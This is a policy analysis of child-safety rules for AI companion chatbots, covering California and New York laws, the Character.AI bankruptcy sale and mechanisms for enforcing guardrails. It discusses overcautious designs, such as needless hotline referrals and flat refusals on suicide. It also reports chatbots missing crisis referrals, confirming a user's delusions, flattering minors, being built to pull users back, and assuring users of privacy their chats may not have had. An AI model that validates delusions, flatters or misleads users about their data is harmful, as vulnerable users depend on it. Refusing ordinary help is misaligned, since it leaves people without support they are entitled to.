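Australia let industry groups draft its codes on keeping children away from harmful material, and in September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner registered a set that covers AI companions. Registration made the codes enforceable, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Since March 2026, the chatbot services the codes cover have had to keep children from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. If the commissioner finds a draft code inadequate, she can reject it and write a standard herself. This is close to the bargain that Segerson and Miceli modelled, with the commissioner's own standard as the threat.

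### The same crisis referral, promised and required

Long before SB 243 required it, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT would direct people in crisis to help. The table compares that promise with the law's requirement.

| | OpenAI's promise | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | ChatGPT users, in any state | Every companion chatbot available in California |
| Proof | A state must show that OpenAI's statements misled consumers | A user must show a violation that injured her |
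| Penalty | None for ending it openly; possible penalties for deception | At least $1,000 per violation, paid to the injured user |
| Remedy for the injured | A claim under general tort or consumer law | A right to sue under the statute, with legal fees |
| Permanence | OpenAI can end it at any time | The legislature has to amend or repeal it |
| Speed of change | Days or weeks | Usually a year or more |
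| Risk of error | Limited to one company, which can fix it | Shared by the industry until the law changes |

The statute's biggest advantage is that it covers companion apps, which a promise from OpenAI does not. In the test by Liao and colleagues, companion apps rarely referred users to crisis services, whereas general assistants usually did. Californians who use companion apps now have a legal claim to a referral.

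Proving a claim under the law may be harder than it looks. If a chatbot fails to refer a suicidal 15-year-old in Sacramento to crisis services, the company can argue that it maintained a protocol, as the law requires, and that software sometimes fails. Her lawyer can reply that the protocol must include "providing a notification" when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and that she never received one. The law's text supports either reading. She would also have to show that the missing referral injured her, which raises the same question of causation as the Raines' case.

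SB 243 has not yet made referrals reliable. More than seven months after the law took effect, Common Sense Media retested ChatGPT and found that it still missed about a quarter of the referrals it should have made. Some of the misses concerned depression or eating disorders, which the law does not mention, but others concerned suicide and self-harm.

A stronger penalty could produce the opposite mistake, needless referrals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed referral costs a company $1,000 and a needless one costs it 10 cents because an annoyed user chats a little less. The company then does best to show a hotline number whenever the chance of a real crisis exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If only one missed referral in 100 leads to a claim, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100, which would still put hotline numbers in many ordinary conversations about sadness. A law that penalised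 a high miss rate, measured on a sample of conversations, would avoid some of this because a company could comply by improving its classifier.

Statutes are also less permanent than they appear in the table. California rewrote SB 243's rules for minors within 11 months of passing them. Software updates are faster, but the rewrite suggests that legislators can correct their mistakes if they keep paying attention.

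### The case for a duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that lists of required features are not enough. They want Congress to impose a duty of care, backed by safety evaluations for minors and published results. Their main objection to voluntary promises is that companies have a commercial incentive to keep users engaged, and can quietly drop a safeguard that interferes with this. They cite leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". They add that teenagers may move to whichever chatbot has the fewest safeguards, so one careful company can't protect them.

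They also contend that OpenAI would probably have caught the missed referrals in ChatGPT for Teens if the law had required a risk assessment. That is less certain, because OpenAI already tests its models on self-harm and disputes Common Sense Media's findings. An assessment finds only the failures it tests for, and a company that chooses its own test conversations may choose easy ones. Publication is the more useful half of the proposal because it would let outsiders see which conversations the company chose. Adam's Law requires assessments and audits but keeps most of the results from parents.

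The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the privacy group EPIC, instead treats chatbots as products and holds their makers responsible for injuries, as the maker of a faulty airbag would be. A legislature that adopted it could settle whether a chatbot is a product, which judges have been arguing about since Garcia. The bill would also cover adults, whose protection Adam's Law mostly leaves to SB 243.

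### The patchwork and who pays for it

Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, accepts that some rules are necessary. The policies she supports include addressing conversations about suicide, setting standards for AI that gives professional advice, and disclosing paid content. But she opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and laws that blame sycophancy, and she would leave much of the rest to parents and industry standards. Adam's Law includes at least two of the policies she opposes, because it limits children's time with chatbots and restricts flattery.

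The two sides' proposals on age are more similar than they sound. Ambrose wants operating systems to offer parents a "child flag" that apps would have to check, so that chatbots don't have to collect more personal data. California's age signal also comes from the device. The main difference is that her flag is optional, and the children most at risk may have parents who never turn it on.

Rules in California and New York illustrate the patchwork she warns about. From July 2027, a national chatbot will have to limit a child's sessions in California and, in New York, forget the child's personal details after 12 hours. The simplest solution is to build one teen mode that meets the strictest rule on every point and use it everywhere. That would be inconvenient, but it would give teenagers in states with no law the same protection. The approach fails only where two laws conflict. New York's memory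 rule might conflict with a crisis system that relies on a child's history, though a company could avoid part of the problem by choosing California's helpline option.

Small companies would pay proportionately more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) records the American Innovators Network's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would be trivial for OpenAI but take a fifth of the revenue of an app earning $1 million a year. But exempting small companies would be risky, because a companion app with ten employees can reach a million teenagers. The industry standards that Ambrose favours could cost less than audits, but such standards have a poor record when nobody outside the industry measures compliance.

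New York's Business Council made a broader complaint, arguing that S 9051 would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. This overstates the bill's reach, because a homework assistant without the 12 features would remain lawful. But a company that can't guarantee its model will never flatter a 17-year-old may exclude minors rather than risk paying $25,000 for each lapse.

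### Age checks, privacy and speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to these laws on behalf of users, not companies. Adam's Law lets a parent relax the time limits, but a 17-year-old who doesn't trust her parents can't relax them herself, so Mullin's objection to the federal CHATBOT Act applies here too. Lecher reports that the foundation asked Newsom to veto a separate law on addictive social media because it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The same argument applies to a chatbot that can answer questions a teenager is afraid to ask at home.

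Age checks raise a privacy problem for adults too. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sexually transmitted infection or a violent husband may not want to attach a name to the question. New York tried to address this by requiring companies to offer at least two ways to establish age, at least one of which must either work without a government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* notes that companies must also delete the age data after the check. These rules reduce the risk if companies follow them, but an adult who refuses every method will get the restricted version.

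The courts have not settled how far states can go. Many state laws on children's online safety have faced First Amendment challenges (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. The ruling should help states defend age checks for sexual role-play with chatbots. It offers less support for age checks on a general assistant like ChatGPT, because most of what ChatGPT writes is lawful for children to read. The Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors for a similar reason.

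Risk assessment requirements may also be open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made online services report on how their designs might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the law was probably compelling companies to give opinions about speech and making them act as censors for the state. A challenger could make the same argument against Adam's Law, or against the published evaluations that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants. California would answer that Adam's Law concerns injuries caused by a company's own product. That answer is stronger for addictive design or missing crisis referrals than for flattery, and much depends on whether judges treat a chatbot's replies as speech.

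### How companies shape the rules

Companies are trying to shape chatbot laws before the courts rule. In an NPR investigation, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported in September that Google was helping to draft state bills while pressing for loopholes, and that technology companies wanted wording that would exempt some of their key products. Google has also published its own proposals for Congress, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which include disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards for minors, and a "pause-and-direct" procedure for when someone asks about self-harm.

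Small differences in a law's wording can determine whom it protects. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared similar bills in several states. Hawaii's bill applied its disclosure rules for children only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only minors who held an account. A company could therefore suspect that a user without an account was 13 and still avoid the duties. One critic called this a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to the provisions, but for different reasons. New York's S 9051 also refers to actual knowledge, but it largely closes the gap by requiring an age check before a company can offer the banned features to anyone.

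Companies can help legislators write workable rules because their engineers know what a classifier can detect. A rule that no model can meet would only encourage companies to exclude teenagers. But legislators can't easily tell whether a company's warning reflects a technical limit or a commercial interest.

California legislators weakened SB 243 during the 2025 session, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, dropped its opposition and praised the bill for avoiding an "overbroad ban", CalMatters (2025) reported. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups withdrew their support and backed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation.

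Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Lobbying probably mattered, but AB 1064 was also flawed. It might have excluded minors from chatbots altogether, because no developer can promise that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply.

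A week later, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure that reused much of the vetoed text, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reported that the measure added independent audits and a ban on selling children's data. A ballot measure is a serious threat to a company because the governor can't veto it and the legislature usually can't amend it freely afterwards.

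In early 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed a combined measure. Other child-safety and civil-society groups objected that a company should not negotiate its own regulation with one charity, outside the normal legislative process, and the partners stopped the campaign. But according to the committee analysis, legislators built SB 1119 on the measure's framework. OpenAI therefore helped shape a law named after a boy whose parents, the Raines, are suing the company. Both the Raines and OpenAI then supported the law, which OpenAI said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher.

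OpenAI has reasons to support even a strong law. It already has age prediction, parental controls and staff to run them, so complying costs it less than it costs a smaller rival, and it may prefer a state statute to AB 1064 or a ballot measure. The text also became weaker in some ways and stricter in others between June and September 2026. The June version required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of harm. The final version requires action only over an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and lets companies offer a helpline instead. The June version banned push notifications only at certain hours, but the final version requires them to be off unless a parent allows them.

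New York's legislators gave the industry a smaller role. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, praised S 9051 because lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates had written it, rather than the companies it regulates. CCIA (2026), the trade group that had come round to SB 243, asked Hochul to veto S 9051 in a letter of 1 July. Independence from the industry probably explains why the law is so strict. It may also explain some of the drafting problems, since an engineer who had built a crisis classifier would have noticed the problem a 12-hour memory causes for one.

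## Can voluntary guardrails be withdrawn or avoided?

A company can drop a voluntary guardrail whenever it chooses, and so can whoever buys the company. Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than 11 months after it stopped minors from holding open-ended chats. Five weeks later it signed a sale contract that did not require the buyer to keep the ban. Guardrails can also fail while in place, because teenagers can move to other apps and many of the people at risk are adults.

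### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep running while it reorganises its debts or sells itself. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational burdens, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million and emphasised high development costs. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The licence would not make Disney responsible for the app, so its users' safety would depend on whoever bought the rest of the business.

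Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a notice. According to the Illinois Attorney General, they warned that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a future buyer could reverse them. They also set nine conditions for any buyer. According to Rijo, these included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and a ban on using chats to train models beyond what users had agreed to.

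The attorneys general were right about the risk of reversal. Neither California nor New York has banned open-ended chat for minors, so a new owner could readmit 15-year-olds if it met the conditions in each state's chatbot laws. It would have some reason to keep them out, since minors probably brought in only about a tenth of the revenue but attracted many of the lawsuits.

### What happens to lawsuits, chats and promises

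A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Families with claims become creditors and are usually paid after lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the case. The two winning bids in December totaled $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's reported debts even before legal fees. The pause does not normally protect other defendants, so a family that has also sued an executive or an investor can usually continue that part of the case.

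Governments can continue suits that protect the public after a company files for bankruptcy, but they can collect money only through the bankruptcy. Kentucky wants an injunction against Character Technologies, penalties and the company's gains from the alleged violations, according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*. If the company went bankrupt, Kentucky could still seek the injunction, but it would achieve little once the company had sold its app, unless it also bound the buyer.

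Users' chats are an asset the company can sell, within limits. If a company has told customers it won't transfer their personal data, it must either keep to that policy or get a judge's approval after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise the court. Character.AI's policy said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous", because parts of it suggested the company could sell some chat histories. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot said it would share nothing without their permission.

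The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). That phrase mainly concerns debts and lawsuits. The ban on open-ended chat was a company policy, so a buyer would not be bound by it even without those terms. But SB 243 is a statute, so a new owner has to comply with it from the day it starts operating the app.

### What the court has decided

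At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that the court would overrule objections to the auction rules from the states and the Justice Department's bankruptcy office (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). The revised rules, which the court issued on 4 November, kept a $700,000 fee for Disney if another bidder beat it, but dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

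A day later the company filed a template contract for prospective buyers of the app. The contract contained none of the nine conditions and barred the buyer from treating a state investigation as a serious problem with the business, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and had offered $10 million.

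Character.AI's statements in the signed contract about users' consent, age checks and minors would lapse when the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after closing. The buyer also wanted a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent and clearing it of liability for earlier conversations. A buyer can reasonably refuse liability for a previous owner's mistakes, but refusing any rules for its own conduct is harder to justify.

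The privacy safeguards came from the court, which had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman by 23 November, according to Cedar News' *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) describes the role as reviewing any sale that involves accounts, chats or the AI models and advising the judge on the privacy consequences. The advice does not bind the judge, and the role does not cover how chatbots behave with minors, including whether they should flirt with them.

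On the same day, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale itself, saying the buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The chats covered topics such as self-harm and eating disorders, and the company had linked them to users' profiles and to risk scores for people it had flagged. Hong (2026) also found that the deal set no privacy limits on the buyer, in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026).

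*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth more than $32 million and that, as a concession, the buyer would not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Excluding minors' accounts evidently did not stop the price from rising well above the original $10 million, although competition from a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, probably helped.

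The attorneys general had asked for children's chats to be left out of the sale, so their objection may well have led to the concession. But the concession would miss the chats of a 13-year-old who registered as an adult, and Rijo reported that the states think millions of children may have done so. The sale also includes the AI models, along with anything they learned from minors' chats.

Character.AI disputes that the deal is a data sale. It says the buyer will keep the app running and needs the chat histories so that users can continue without interruption. This is a fair point for current users, since a sudden shutdown would hurt some of those most attached to the app. But many account holders no longer use it. Smalley puts monthly users at 12 million worldwide, while the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, so at least nine million of those accounts were probably inactive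 in a typical month. Their owners may never learn that the buyer has their conversations.

The company also said that the buyer was committed to maintaining its "high safety and privacy standards", but it mentioned no term that would let a user or a state enforce this. The buyer belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). The court had not approved either sale by early December. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete both sales around the end of the month.

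Buyers sometimes accept such terms. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought it and agreed to keep the company's privacy policy and let customers delete their data. That buyer had a reputation to protect with the same customers, unlike a company formed the day before its bid.

### Reversals and corrections

A company can loosen a guardrail without abandoning safety. For example, OpenAI would be correcting a mistake if it stopped ChatGPT from showing hotline numbers to teenagers who ask about ADHD. A change is more likely to be a correction if the company has evidence that the guardrail was failing and if another measure now addresses the same risk.

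Replika is a fairly clear example of a company withdrawing a guardrail. After the Italian order of February 2023, its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. In March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February, many of whom had complained about losing it. They had a real grievance, because the product they had paid for had changed overnight. But Italy's regulator later found that Luka had no effective way to keep children out, so the original concern remained.

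OpenAI's rules on self-harm are harder to judge. In an amended complaint filed in October 2025, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had weakened them twice before Adam's death. Earlier rules required the model to refuse to discuss the subject. According to the complaint, rules from May 2024 barred it from ending such conversations, and in February 2025 OpenAI moved suicide from its list of prohibited content to a group of subjects that required care. OpenAI can defend these changes as a correction, because a flat refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. That defence would be more convincing with test results from the time showing that the new rules directed more people to help.

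The same month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and would now relax the restrictions for adults in most cases because it had better tools to reduce the risks. The public first saw some evidence for this about two weeks later, when OpenAI published results showing that an updated GPT-5 handled difficult conversations better.

Some guardrails weaken without any announcement. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT named crisis hotlines less often after its teen mode launched, though OpenAI probably did not intend that.

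No major chatbot company is publicly known to have dropped a ban or a parental control that it adopted for minors after 2024. Meta's suspension of its AI characters for teenagers was temporary from the start, so ending it would not break a promise. This record is encouraging, but lawsuits and public attention were still growing during this period, so it is weak evidence of what companies would do if both faded.

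Under the economic formula for voluntary guardrails, a company may keep a guardrail that it would no longer agree to build. In the earlier example, a company refused to build a guardrail that cost 25 once weaker interest in Congress had lowered its limit to 20. If 15 of the 25 was the cost of building it, a company that had already built it would compare only the remaining 10 with the limit, and keep it. Software such as parental controls therefore tends to remain after the pressure that produced it has eased. A company is more likely to withdraw a ban, because most of the ban's cost is revenue that the company loses every month.

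### Where do excluded teenagers go?

No public figures show where Character.AI's teenagers went after November 2025. The 2026 surveys cover chatbots in general or give no separate figures for former Character.AI users. By the company's own count, its monthly users fell from about 20 million when it announced the ban to 12 million a year later. Fewer than two million of the original users said they were minors, so the ban on declared minors cannot explain most of the fall. The rest may be due to children with adult accounts leaving, adults losing interest and differences in how the company counted users.

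Age checks on pornography sites provide better evidence that people switch services when one adds restrictions. In American states that required the checks, searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by almost as much, according to a 2025 study led by David Lang. But the data also include searches by adults, who may have switched to avoid showing an ID. A teenager attached to a particular chatbot character may be less willing to switch than someone looking for a video.

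Leaving Character.AI for another chatbot would not always make a teenager less safe. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, Grok did about as badly as Character.AI's characters, while GPT-5.5 did far better. If those results apply to teenagers, switching to Grok would leave the danger about the same, and switching to ChatGPT would greatly reduce it. The greater worry is small companion apps that nobody has tested. The attorneys general also sent their December 2025 letter to some of these apps' makers, including Chai AI, Luka and Nomi AI, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. But a small company with few assets has less to fear from a lawsuit.

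It is still unclear whether Character.AI's ban reduced teenagers' use of companion chatbots or only moved it to other apps or to accounts with false ages. A survey could settle much of this by asking teenagers which companion apps they used before and after the ban, and whether they had given a false age.

### What about adults?

Stein-Erik Soelberg and many of the people in the press reports of delusions were adults. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people a week, most of them presumably over 18.

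For adults, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks, retrained its models to handle distress better, withdrew GPT-4o and launched Trusted Contact. Character.AI's 2026 measures for users who mention self-harm also applied to adults, according to Giella. OpenAI's retraining probably matters most, because it applies even to people who never change their settings.

Trusted Contact requires an adult to choose someone in advance, and a man who believes that his relatives are plotting against him is unlikely to choose one of them. It also covers suicide risk, whereas Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions. Alerting someone without the user's permission would catch more of these cases, but it would also reveal private conversations that adults have a right to have. Someone who feared such an alert might stop confiding in the chatbot without turning to anyone else.

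There is a better case for guardrails that disclose nothing to third parties, such as declining to confirm that a neighbour is a spy, suggesting a doctor, or ending a role-play that has become part of a delusion. Adults also have less protection than minors in the sale of Character.AI, because the exclusion covers only accounts the company has identified as belonging to users under 18.

### Making a promise harder to withdraw

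| Method | Who enforces it | Main cost | Use by chatbot companies, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent order | The regulator or state that obtained it | Years of reports, and penalties for violations | Meta, Google and Snap, over privacy |
| Settlement terms that bind later owners | The other party, through a court | A lower sale price | None publicly known |
| Independent audit | The state attorney general, under Adam's Law | Auditors' fees and staff time | None yet required for child safety in California |
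| Certification | The certifier, by withdrawing its mark | Fees and regular inspections | No major company known to hold one for child safety |
| Legal protection for meeting a standard | Courts, when someone sues | Some injured users may lose a claim | Available in Utah for mental health chatbots |

A consent order is the strongest of these, because a company that breaks it can face penalties without the government having to prove the original misconduct. FTC orders often last 20 years and usually bind a company's successors. They can also cover products that did not exist when the company signed. In January 2025 the FTC said it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department as a result of reviewing the company's compliance with a 2014 privacy order. No resulting lawsuit is publicly known. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware are the closest equivalent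 for teenagers' safety, but they don't require any particular guardrail.

The states have been asking Judge Shannon for terms that survive a sale. If the judge wrote age checks into the sale order, the new owner would risk sanctions for dropping them. But under the November contract, the order could not put duties on the buyer without its agreement, so adding the nine conditions could let the buyer walk away. Creditors, possibly including injured families, would then depend on the backup bid. A state can avoid that risk by insisting on such terms when it settles with a financially healthy company, although a later buyer might still ask a bankruptcy court to release it from them. Garcia's settlement with Character.AI may include such terms, but the parties kept it confidential.

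Audits and certificates are only as reliable as the people who carry them out. Facebook's outside privacy assessor approved its controls for a period when the Cambridge Analytica data scandal was unfolding. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, paid $200,000 in 2014 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews it claimed to have done. In both cases, the company under review paid for the assessment. A regulator could reduce that conflict of interest by choosing the assessor itself or repeating a sample of the tests.

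Legal protection gives companies a lasting reason to keep a guardrail, because they lose the protection if they drop it. A 2025 Utah law gives makers of mental health chatbots a defence against some claims if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. Doing so may cost a small company less than fighting one lawsuit. But a company could satisfy such a law with good paperwork while its chatbot kept missing crises, and a family would then lose a claim it would otherwise have had. Legislators could instead tie the protection to measured results, such as a low rate of missed crisis referrals in tests the company did not design, and require the company to pass again each year to keep it.
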